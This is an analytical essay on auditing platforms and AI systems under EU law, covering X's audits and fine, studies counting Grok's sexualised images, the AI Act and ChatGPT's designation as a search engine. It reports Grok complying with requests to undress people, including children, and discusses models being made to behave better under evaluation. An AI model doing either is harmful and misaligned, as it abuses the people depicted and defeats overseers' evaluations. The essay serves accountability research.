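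Those measures work well for a recommendation algorithm's code, which researchers can examine in a secure environment without taking it away. They would work less well for the AI Overviews request, where the finding itself could be commercially sensitive. If Google's records showed a large loss of traffic, publishers and competition authorities could use the published result against the company. But the result could embarrass Google without revealing a trade secret, because a competitor would learn little from total clicks by country about how Google writes its summaries or ranks websites.

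Halil and colleagues criticised the draft rules on mediation because they let the platform choose and pay the mediator. Under the final rules the platform still pays, but the coordinator has to agree to the choice and check that the mediator is impartial. Mediation cannot force the coordinator to change its decision, so a biased mediator could do only limited damage. Delay is a bigger problem for researchers, since a platform that expects to lose can still gain up to 65 working days by asking for mediation.

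Researchers have a weaker position in these talks because the coordinator does not have to invite them, even though the coordinator may agree to change the data they receive. Halil and colleagues also pointed out that mediation does not cover complaints that a platform has delivered incomplete or inaccurate data. Researchers would have to take such complaints to the coordinator or the Commission, and might not notice the problem if they had nothing to compare the data with.

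A platform can also go to court. Matheson advises that a company in Ireland may need to challenge the reasoned request under Irish broadcasting law, within a short time limit, if it believes the researcher is entitled to no data at all. The first few cases could settle many of these disputes, but the researchers involved may wait a long time for their data.

### The UK's slower start

The UK has not yet built a system of researcher access, although Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows for a framework for research into online safety. She is the lead author of a taskforce report that recommends three routes. Researchers could scrape public data with clearer guidance and, later, a legal safe harbour. Users could donate their own data through a standard process, and an independent body could give researchers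 access to data that only the platforms hold. This plan would depend less on a single approval process than Article 40(4) does, because scraping and data donation could improve while the government sets up the independent body. But neither scraping nor donation can show how many people nationwide stop at Google's summary. The independent body could obtain such figures, but the UK still has to decide how to fund and govern it. Meanwhile, British researchers can apply under the DSA if their project concerns risks in the EU, even if they don't live there.

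## X and Grok: all three kinds of audit on one company

In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first DSA fine, to X (formerly Twitter), partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. Later that month, X users began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI and built into X, to undress people, including children, in photographs. By then X had paid for two DSA audits, and the second had reached no conclusion on how X handled systemic risks. Campaign groups then measured the problem without being asked to by X.

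| Date | Route | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2023 | Mandated audit | X submits its first risk assessment, 17 days late |
| 18 December 2023 | Regulator | The Commission opens an investigation of X |
| 12 July 2024 | Researcher access | The Commission provisionally finds that X obstructs researchers |
| 27 August 2024 | Mandated audit | X's first auditor finds its measures against systemic risks ineffective |
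| 1 September 2025 | Mandated audit | A new auditor gives no conclusion on systemic risks or access to public data |
| 5 December 2025 | Researcher access | The Commission fines X |
| 29 December 2025 | – | X launches a feature for altering photos with Grok |
| 5 January 2026 | Adversarial audit | The first study of Grok's images appears |
| 9 and 14 January 2026 | – | X restricts the feature |
| 22 January 2026 | Adversarial audit | Two estimates put the number of sexualised images in the millions |
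| 26 January 2026 | Regulator | The Commission opens an investigation of Grok on X |
| 16 July 2026 | Researcher access | The Commission accepts X's plan to give researchers data |
| 24 September 2026 | – | The US government backs X's court challenge to the fine |

### Two auditors in two years

FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) found that X did not measure whether its safeguards worked, relied on users to state their own age, and had not properly assessed the risks of its recommender systems. X had also treated its policy of limiting the reach of some borderline posts, rather than removing them, purely as a safeguard, and FTI wanted it to assess the policy's risks too. No other platform received a negative conclusion on its systemic risk duties in the first round of audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

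FTI reported that it could collect less evidence for these conclusions because X considered some information commercially or legally privileged. It also found that X's compliance staff had struggled to assert their authority within the company.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with the auditor. This was a weak reason, because X could have measured whether its safeguards worked without knowing how the Commission would rule.

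X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. BDO belongs to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which advises auditors in many cases to withhold conclusions on duties that the Commission is investigating. In *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO followed that advice for ten of 75 provisions, including those on systemic risks and on researchers' access to public data. For another 14, no relevant case had arisen during the year, so BDO checked only how X had designed its procedures. BDO gave positive conclusions on the other 51, some with comments.

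Albert asks whether this amounts to audit capture. The suspicion is reasonable, since X could predict what BDO would do, and Pornhub kept FTI after a negative finding. However, X's reasons for the change are not public, and some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence. BDO's overall opinion was still formally negative, but its audit did not check whether X had fixed the weaknesses FTI found.

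FTI may have been too lenient about X's public library of ads. It found that X met its duty to provide the library, though it recommended smaller download files, a better search function and changes to the information stored about removed ads. The Commission later found X in breach. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes some of the evidence, including that users could not search by an ad's content or by who had paid for it. The search tool also made every user wait through 100 checks of two seconds each, so even an empty report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025) shows that X cited the audit's conclusions in its defence, so a paid auditor's finding gave X an argument against the regulator.

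### Grok in X's risk assessments

X did not mention Grok as a possible risk in any of its first three yearly risk assessments, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a low risk. On protecting minors, the assessments dealt mostly with age checks and children's access to the platform, and less with what other people might do with children's pictures.

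X's third assessment covered the year to June 2025, so it could not have described a feature that X launched that December. But the DSA also requires a platform to assess a new function before launch if the function is likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks. The Commission is now investigating, among other things, whether X did this for Grok.

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and the three variants of Grok. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the DSA also covers, though X might argue that it is a separate product. Her conclusion seems right for the version at the centre of the scandal, since users prompted it in a post on X and it replied there with the image. It is harder to defend for Grok's own website and app, which people can use without opening X.

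X's 2026 risk assessment acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that it mostly treats such images as content made elsewhere. By then, outside studies had estimated that Grok had posted millions of sexualised images on X. The more direct remedy was to stop Grok from making them, but an assessment that looks mainly at images made elsewhere will tend to recommend detecting and removing them.

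### Counting Grok's images

AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, published the first study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January, using images collected three days earlier. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, published a larger estimate on 22 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describe CCDH's sample.

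| | AI Forensics | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 9 January |
| Images examined | 20,000, collected without filtering by content | 20,000, drawn at random from 4.6 million |
| Classified by | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini |
| What it counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Sexualised images |
| Main result | 53% of images | 65% of images, or about 3 million in total |
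| Children | 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, clothed or not | About 23,000 sexualised images in total |
| Check by hand | 100 images, plus those of apparent minors | All images of children |

Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, and the results matched the model's percentages. A check of that size has a margin of error of about ten points, so it supports "roughly half" better than 53%. He neither claimed that his collection was complete nor estimated a total for X.

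His 2% for young people corresponds to about 400 images. Among them he found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, including bikinis and transparent clothes. In most of the other cases he examined, a teenager had posted her own picture with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests, and Grok complied.

The CCDH study could estimate a total because it used a random sample. With 20,000 images in the sample, the estimate of 3 million has a sampling error of only about 30,000. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on about 100 of those images. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000.

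Mistakes by the classifier matter more for the larger figure. The security news site Red Hot Cyber reports that the classifier had an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that were really sexualised with the share of sexualised images that it flagged. The score does not show whether false alarms or missed images were more common. If every mistake was a false alarm, the true total would be about 2.7 million, and if every mistake was a missed image, it would be about 3.3 million. For children, the group's manual check removed false alarms but could not find images that the classifier had missed, so that figure may be too low.

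*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a separate analysis for The New York Times, estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. That is close to CCDH's figure for women of almost 2 million, reported in Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

Others have made the results sound more certain than they were. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, but the digital rights network EDRi described all 3 million images as non-consensual. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's figure was an estimate, not a minimum, and some images it counted as sexualised may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

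There is better evidence that some of Grok's output was criminal. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that trained analysts found images of girls aged 11 to 13 that were illegal under UK law and appeared to come from Grok's image tool. The analysts found them through a dark web forum, so the images do not show how common such material was on X.

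### What X changed in January

X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it added technical barriers meant to stop all users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

The paywall alone probably does not explain this fall. Verified accounts requested 22% of Grok's images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. That change would cut the number of images but not the share showing minimal attire, unless paying users tended to request different kinds of images. AI Forensics infers that X had added some safeguards, which seems likely, although the outcry may also have changed what people asked for.

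The first study may have helped bring about these changes, but its effect cannot be separated from the effects of press coverage and regulators. The UK's Ofcom had already contacted X and xAI urgently, according to Newswav's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X*. CCDH's estimate came out after both restrictions, so it cannot have caused either.

The restrictions also moved some of the problem elsewhere. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X. Months later, WIRED found that sexualised fakes of famous women that users had made with Grok's image tool were still public, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI then removed the examples the reporters had found.

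### The fine for obstructing researchers

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches: misleading blue "verified" badges, the faulty ads library, and obstacles to researchers seeking public data. The obstacles to researchers accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to *European Commission hits Elon Musk's microblog X with 120 million Euro fine* (2025).

Fabbri sets out the Commission's findings. From August to November 2023, researchers could pay up to $5,000 for X's commercial interface, use a free version limited to 1,500 posts a month, or write to an email address that X had not publicised. X then introduced an application form, but approved nobody until late January 2024. By May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of applications. It rejected some applicants only because they lived outside the EU, even though their projects concerned risks inside it.

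Successful applicants could collect a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of what Twitter's old academic programme allowed. That would have been enough for a sample of 20,000 Grok images, so getting approved was the bigger obstacle for a study like CCDH's. X's terms also banned scraping, which researchers need to study how its recommender systems work.

X replied that, without guidance from the Commission, it had balanced researchers' interests against its own. It also argued that it did not prohibit scraping by qualified researchers and had legitimate reasons to stop indiscriminate scraping. The last point is fair, because mass copying can expose personal data and strain a service. The lack of guidance might excuse a slow start, but it hardly explains why X rejected nearly all applicants.

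In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying with the decision. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says X will screen applications faster, provide public data free of charge and change its terms so that they no longer ban scraping by eligible researchers. X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes.

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case. The court had not ruled by then. The separate investigation of Grok was still open in early December 2026.

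### Legal and political pressure on auditors

X had sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier reports about hate speech on the platform. It alleged that the group had scraped X in breach of its terms and had improperly obtained data through another company's software, and it sought damages for lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had said. X appealed.

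The US government also put pressure on such groups. On 23 December 2025, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They included Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive; two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse; and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the DSA. Ahmed lived in the United States, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

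Despite the lawsuit and the visa ban, CCDH studied Grok a few weeks later. But CCDH is an established group that could defend itself in court, unlike most doctoral students who scrape platforms. Even before the visa bans, many researchers in the Irish regulator's survey feared repercussions from studying a platform.

### The censorship argument

X and US officials say their resistance defends free speech and American companies. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's decision on 28 January 2026 and called it a "secret censorship decision". The Justice Department argues that the Commission is trying to regulate American companies that are not present in the EU, and that the fine could affect other US businesses.

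The censorship charge does not fit this decision well, because none of the three breaches concerned a failure to remove posts. The decision requires X to disclose more about its ads and data, and to stop misleading people about who is verified. The House committee was right that the decision was secret, since the Commission had not published it.

The charge is more plausible for the DSA's rules on systemic risk. These cover effects on "civic discourse", a term so broad that a cautious platform might suppress lawful opinions. X could point to FTI, which treated a policy of leaving posts up as a possible source of risk, but FTI only asked X to assess the policy. The charge is weakest for Grok's images, because sexual images of children are also illegal in the United States, and an altered photograph of a private person contributes little to public debate.

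The Justice Department's objection about jurisdiction is partly right. The Commission addressed its decision to X's company in Dublin, two parent companies and Musk. The Dublin company is in the EU, so the objection can only matter for the other three. The Commission included them because it considers Musk and the companies he controls to be a single provider.

### Which findings reached whom

Users and journalists noticed Grok's images before any auditor did, but uninvited auditors were the first to measure them. Sixteen months earlier, X's first paid auditor, FTI Consulting, had told X to identify and label "generated or manipulated content". Labels would not have stopped Grok from undressing people, but to follow the recommendation, X would have had to consider what AI images could do on its platform before it let Grok edit people's photographs. X rejected this and FTI's other recommendations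 on systemic risk, and its next auditor did not follow them up.

Secrecy also kept outsiders from noticing the warning signs. X published its audit report, but the Commission refused to release X's 2023 risk assessment. The European Ombudsman has since confirmed her finding of maladministration in that case.

Outside research did reach the Commission in the case about ads and data. A French research institute had found that X's ads library contained only 58% of the ads shown to a sample of French users. Anyone with enough users willing to share their ads could have done the same test. The Commission's own research supported the result, and its decision cited the institute's study. X's paid auditor had found the library compliant, despite having far more access than the institute.

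The Commission opened its Grok investigation four days after CCDH's estimate. It must have begun preparing earlier, and the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) does not mention the studies. The studies showed what Grok had posted, but not whether X had assessed the danger before launch. A paid auditor could ask X for such an assessment and report whether one exists, but if X's auditor follows BDO's practice, it will withhold a conclusion because the Commission is investigating. Vetted researchers could ask for internal records, such as how often Grok refused a request, but by mid-September 2026 the authorities had not approved any application for non-public data.

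So far, only the December 2025 decision has forced X to act on an outside finding, and it did not concern Grok. It may also produce a more demanding audit. Under the plan that the Commission accepted in July, an external auditor must check X's changes for researchers and its ads library, and X must carry out every recommendation in full, whereas it had been free to reject FTI's advice. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered the plan's audit measures insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X has to take into account.

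## General-purpose AI: the EU AI Act and the designation of ChatGPT

The DSA's strictest duties depend on a service's size. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, so it also covers tools with few users, such as software that scores job applicants or welfare recipients. The Act classes these uses as "high-risk". It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. ChatGPT runs on such models, and since August 2026 it has also counted as a very large search engine under the DSA.

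### Who checks a high-risk system

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight. Most providers do this themselves. According to Hartmann and colleagues, these providers examine their own quality management and technical documentation, and no outsider has to approve the result. Other systems must be assessed by a notified body, a certification organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

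| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, welfare and most other uses on the Act's list | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully followed official standards; otherwise a notified body, or a regulator for police and immigration systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under existing product law, which is often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

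The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. Lawmakers postponed the rules for listed uses, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026, because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

A notified body has nearly white-box access. The provider must give it access to the training and test data, and it can ask for the trained model and its parameters and run its own tests. The certificates it issues are valid for up to five years.

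The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, much as a platform hires its DSA auditor. Under the 2026 law, the European Commission instead assigns the work to a notified body when a system supervised by its AI Office needs an outside assessment, and can withdraw the work immediately if it is poor. These systems include AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. The provider still pays, but a notified body that depends on the Commission for work has less reason to please the provider. However, few systems need an outside assessment.

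Many systems will not be assessed even after the rules apply. A company that sold a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can go on selling it without an assessment unless it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If Rotterdam had kept its welfare model, the city could probably have gone on using it until then.

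A provider can also decide that a system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, even if its use is on the Act's list. The provider must document its reasons, show them to a regulator on request, and register the system in an EU database. The register is a clear improvement on New York's rules, which let employers exempt themselves without telling anyone, although the 2026 law shortened the register's entries.

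### The case for giving researchers access

Hartmann and colleagues argue that this arrangement leaves a gap, because providers know their own systems best but have little reason to search hard for a harm that would keep a product off the market. Few will pay for an outside assessment that the law does not require. Official standards help only partly. Industry has more influence than consumer groups over the bodies that write them, and a company can meet a fairness target while causing harm that the target does not measure. Standards also take a long time to write, so they tend to lag behind new kinds of AI.

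Outsiders could find some of what self-assessment misses, but the Act gives researchers, campaigners and journalists no counterpart to Article 40 of the DSA. Hartmann and colleagues find this surprising because the Act's preamble says researchers should have good data for developing and assessing high-risk systems. They propose that researchers get at least black-box access without accreditation, and that vetted researchers, including campaign groups and journalists, get deeper access.

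The Rotterdam case supports Hartmann and colleagues' doubts about self-assessment, since the city's internal auditors were far more reassuring about the welfare model than the reporters who later tested it. But their paper leaves out audits by regulators, and the Act gives regulators a great deal of access.

### What regulators can demand

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. Article 74 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to give these authorities full access to their documentation and their training and testing data. An authority could therefore have demanded the training data that reporters got in Rotterdam only through the city's mistake. Authorities can also obtain the source code if they need it and other checks have not settled the matter. If a system runs on a general-purpose model and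 an authority cannot get information about that model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant (Article 75, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, have weaker powers. The original Article 77, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, let them request any documentation that the Act requires for listed high-risk systems, as long as they informed the market surveillance authority. Since the 2026 amendment, they have had to send the request to that authority, which must obtain the material without undue delay. The extra step probably makes requests slower, but the new wording covers "any information", and a small equality commission may get further with a regulator's help than on its own. These bodies can still ask the authority to arrange a test if the documents do not show whether a system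 has violated someone's rights.

These powers make the gap narrower than Hartmann and colleagues suggest, but they do not close it. A regulator still has to decide to investigate and do so properly. New York's agency missed most of the potential problems that the state's auditors later found. In Europe, some of the authorities did not exist by the original deadline. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, but a rejected job applicant will have little evidence to offer without data on other applicants. Regulators must also keep much of what they learn confidential, so researchers may be unable to check their conclusions.

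The AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors to help it supervise the systems it is responsible for. Academics could get access this way, but they would work on the AI Office's questions instead of their own.

The 2026 law may also make some uninvited tests riskier. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The most direct way to test a safeguard is to try to get past it. The law's preamble allows such tests for child abuse material where national law provides a defence, so groups like those that counted Grok's images would need legal advice for each country where they ran the tests.

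### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

General-purpose models do not need a conformity assessment, but providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The AI Act uses this term differently from the DSA, to mean large-scale harms that stem from a model's capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons.

Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts prepared the code, which is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, though providers have an extra year for models released before August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the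 Code of Practice*.

Before release, companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions: the company has shown that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or it could not find evaluators after "reasonable efforts". The second exemption could become a loophole if the AI Office accepts half-hearted searches.

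The access may include activations, gradients and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Evaluators may also receive the version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone got around them. Tests of the public version can easily miss this.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets further rules for testing after release. A company must give an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market, the least restricted version and, where available, the chains of thought. The company chooses the evaluators but must publish its criteria for judging applications. It may not train its models on the tests without permission. This rule is sensible because a model that has seen the questions may pass without being any safer.

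The company also promises not to sue evaluators or cut off their access because of their tests or findings. In return, evaluators must meet five conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or endangering public safety. The company can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the risk.

These promises amount to a safe harbour, but only for people to whom the company has given access. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* asks for stronger protection and more detailed guidance on outside evaluations in future versions. Unlike Article 40 of the DSA, the code lets the company decide who gets access, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be tactful if she hopes to test the next model. The code also does not help researchers who want to study a hiring or welfare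 tool, so it fills only part of the gap that Hartmann and colleagues describe.

The AI Office learns far more than the public does. Before releasing a model, the company must send the AI Office a report that includes:

- the results of all evaluations relevant to systemic risk
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each of those evaluations
- the access and resources that outside evaluators received, unless they report this to the AI Office themselves
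- the evaluators' own reports, as far as confidentiality allows

The random samples are a useful check because a company cannot send only favorable ones. The code provides for public summaries, and Partnership on AI wants it to specify more clearly when companies should release them and what they should contain.

### Testing at the laboratories and AVERI's graded audits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now routinely use outside tests for dangerous capabilities when they assess a model's risks before release, but evaluators often get limited access, and their freedom to publish has varied. In 2025 Anthropic let the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. OpenAI let another testing organisation, METR, examine GPT-5, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. Under the code's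 rules for testing after release, a company could normally delay such a report for six weeks but not suppress it.

Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) pointed out in January that nobody was forcing the laboratories to run these evaluations or to report them to a common standard. That is no longer quite true in the EU, where the Commission can now enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. But providers can still comply without following the code of practice, which itself leaves much of the detail to them.

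The article covered the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI. AVERI led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the baseline, and level 2 is the near-term goal. At the highest level, governments could rely on the results to verify a treaty.

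With grades like these, readers of the DSA audits could have told whether a "positive" conclusion rested on a thorough test or a small sample. But a grade for depth would not measure the auditor's independence. AVERI's auditors would work under an agreement with the company they audit, which would make them second-party auditors and expose them to the same risk of capture as firms that audit platforms.

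Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) also discuss the proposal to audit the whole company instead of a single model. A test of one model cannot show whether the company protects its systems from theft, or whether its staff use a more capable unreleased model. The proposal also addresses what they call the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's cars detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and an AI company could likewise arrange for its model to behave better under evaluation. An auditor with access to the company's records and staff is more likely to notice this than one who sees only the model's answers.

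Brundage compares AI audits to the tests that independent laboratories run on vacuum cleaner batteries. The comparison supports outside testing, but it makes auditing AI sound too easy. Batteries of the same design should behave in much the same way, so a laboratory can test a few and certify the rest. An AI company can change its model the week after an audit, and the findings may then no longer apply.

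In the United States, the best-known state laws on the most capable models rely more on disclosure than on audits. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes broadly the same approach. Neither law requires a developer to hire an outside auditor, so a company that used none could comply by disclosing that fact. The EU's code requires outside evaluation unless an exemption applies, but unlike the state laws, it is voluntary. Rozenshtein and Brundage discuss the weaknesses of both state laws and argue for independent audits.

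### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that had included only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot subject to the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold of 45 million. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, notes that the Commission published the companies' figures without endorsing their counting methods. A different method would probably not have changed the outcome, given how far the figure exceeded the threshold.

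The legal question was whether a service that writes answers, instead of listing links, can be a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that it can, because the definition should depend on what a service does for its users. The text of the DSA supports this, since it defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web.

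OpenAI was also in a poor position to object. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA's general rules in its own transparency reports since 2024. Vermeulen and Lemoine are not neutral, having argued for designation as early as 2023, but the reports are public, so readers can check the claim.

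OpenAI must now assess ChatGPT's systemic risks every year and take measures to reduce them. These include risks related to illegal content, elections, the protection of minors and users' mental wellbeing (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give researchers access to data. A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that advertisers across Europe would be able to place ads in ChatGPT, so it will also need a public library of those ads.

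### When the duties start

Reports give three different dates for the deadline. Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) gives the end of November 2026, as does the summary accompanying Stanciuc's article. Rijo gives the end of December. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* give January 2027.

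November is almost certainly a mistake. The DSA gives a company four months to comply from the day the Commission notifies it, and the end of November is only three months after the designation. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) also reports four months, as does Stanciuc's own article. The other two dates are compatible, because a company that has until the end of December to prepare must comply from the start of January. In early December 2026 OpenAI therefore still had a few weeks left to prepare, and its first audit report is not due until around the end of 2027.

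### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. Someone who asks it to improve a cover letter or talks to it about a divorce may never use the search function, and OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million users leaves out people who only chat. The designation plainly covers search, but it is less clear whether OpenAI must also assess the risks of ordinary chat.

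Article 34 of the DSA requires a risk assessment of a service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's chat function could be one such system. Vergnolle made a similar argument about Grok and X. Vermeulen and Lemoine say OpenAI would have to examine the underlying model even if the chat function were not a related system, because the model's training and design affect which sources ChatGPT selects, how it ranks them and what it writes about them.

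OpenAI could reply that this makes a small part of the law its main part. The Commission designated a search engine, and "related systems" would be an odd name for the function that most people think of as ChatGPT. Snapchat's designation gives this reply some support. As Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves mention, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, so one app can contain both covered and uncovered functions.

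The broader reading still seems better for ChatGPT. Snapchat's users know whether they are sending a private message or posting publicly, but ChatGPT can search without being asked to, and the same conversation can include answers with and without a search. If a teenager asked how many painkillers are safe to take, a dangerous answer would count on the narrow reading only if ChatGPT had searched for it. OpenAI could then reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often, which would probably make the answers less reliable. The narrow reading is more convincing for functions that have little to do with finding information, such as role-play.

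The AI Act does not settle the question, but it makes the answer more important. Under the 2026 law, when an AI system is a very large search engine or part of one, the DSA's risk assessment and audit are the starting point for assessing it. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards. If the DSA assessment left out ordinary chat, that starting point would be missing for much of what people do with ChatGPT.

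Under the preamble to the European Union's amending law, the Commission needs a company's agreement to use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse. OpenAI could therefore try to stop the AI Office from using confidential evidence the Commission received through the DSA audit.

### What an auditor could ask

ChatGPT's answers depend on the wording of a question, the information it has stored about the user, and chance. They also change when OpenAI updates the model or its instructions. A screenshot of a bad answer shows that the answer occurred once, but not how often it occurs or whether it still does.

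A paid auditor could start by asking for a record of every change to ChatGPT during the year and for working copies of the earlier versions. Without those copies, an auditor who starts testing in November can learn little about the answers voters got from ChatGPT in March. The auditor could then put the same questions to each version from test accounts with different ages, languages and past conversations.

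Ruling out a 5% error rate takes 59 correct answers in a row. To test a single question, such as how to register to vote, for ten user profiles in each of the EU's 24 official languages, an auditor would need 10 × 24 × 59 = 14,160 answers. A program could collect them in a day, but someone has to judge whether they are right. The auditor would also need a fresh account or a cleared memory for each attempt, since earlier answers could otherwise influence later ones, and would have to start again after any update that might affect the answers.

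No auditor can do this for every subject. It would be more practical for the auditor to check whether OpenAI runs such tests after each update, repeat a sample of them, and add some questions that OpenAI has not seen. The auditor should also ask who set the acceptable error rate. If OpenAI sets the benchmark and the auditor merely accepts it, the audit will have the same weakness as EY's audits of Meta.

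### What a vetted researcher could ask

A vetted researcher could study things that test accounts cannot reveal, such as how often ChatGPT searched the web when people in each country asked about an election, which news sites it cited, and how many people clicked on them. The DSA names media pluralism as a subject for risk assessment, and AlgorithmWatch raised a similar question in its request about Google's AI Overviews.

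To find out whether an update changed people's behaviour, the researcher could ask for the results of any A/B test of the new version. If OpenAI had released the update to everyone at once, she could only compare the weeks before and after it, and an election campaign or a major news story might explain any difference.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle for ChatGPT than for most platforms, because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and debts. Totals would be enough to answer the questions about news sites, but a study of how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis would need the conversations, or at least a way to run a classifier on them inside a secure environment and export only the counts.

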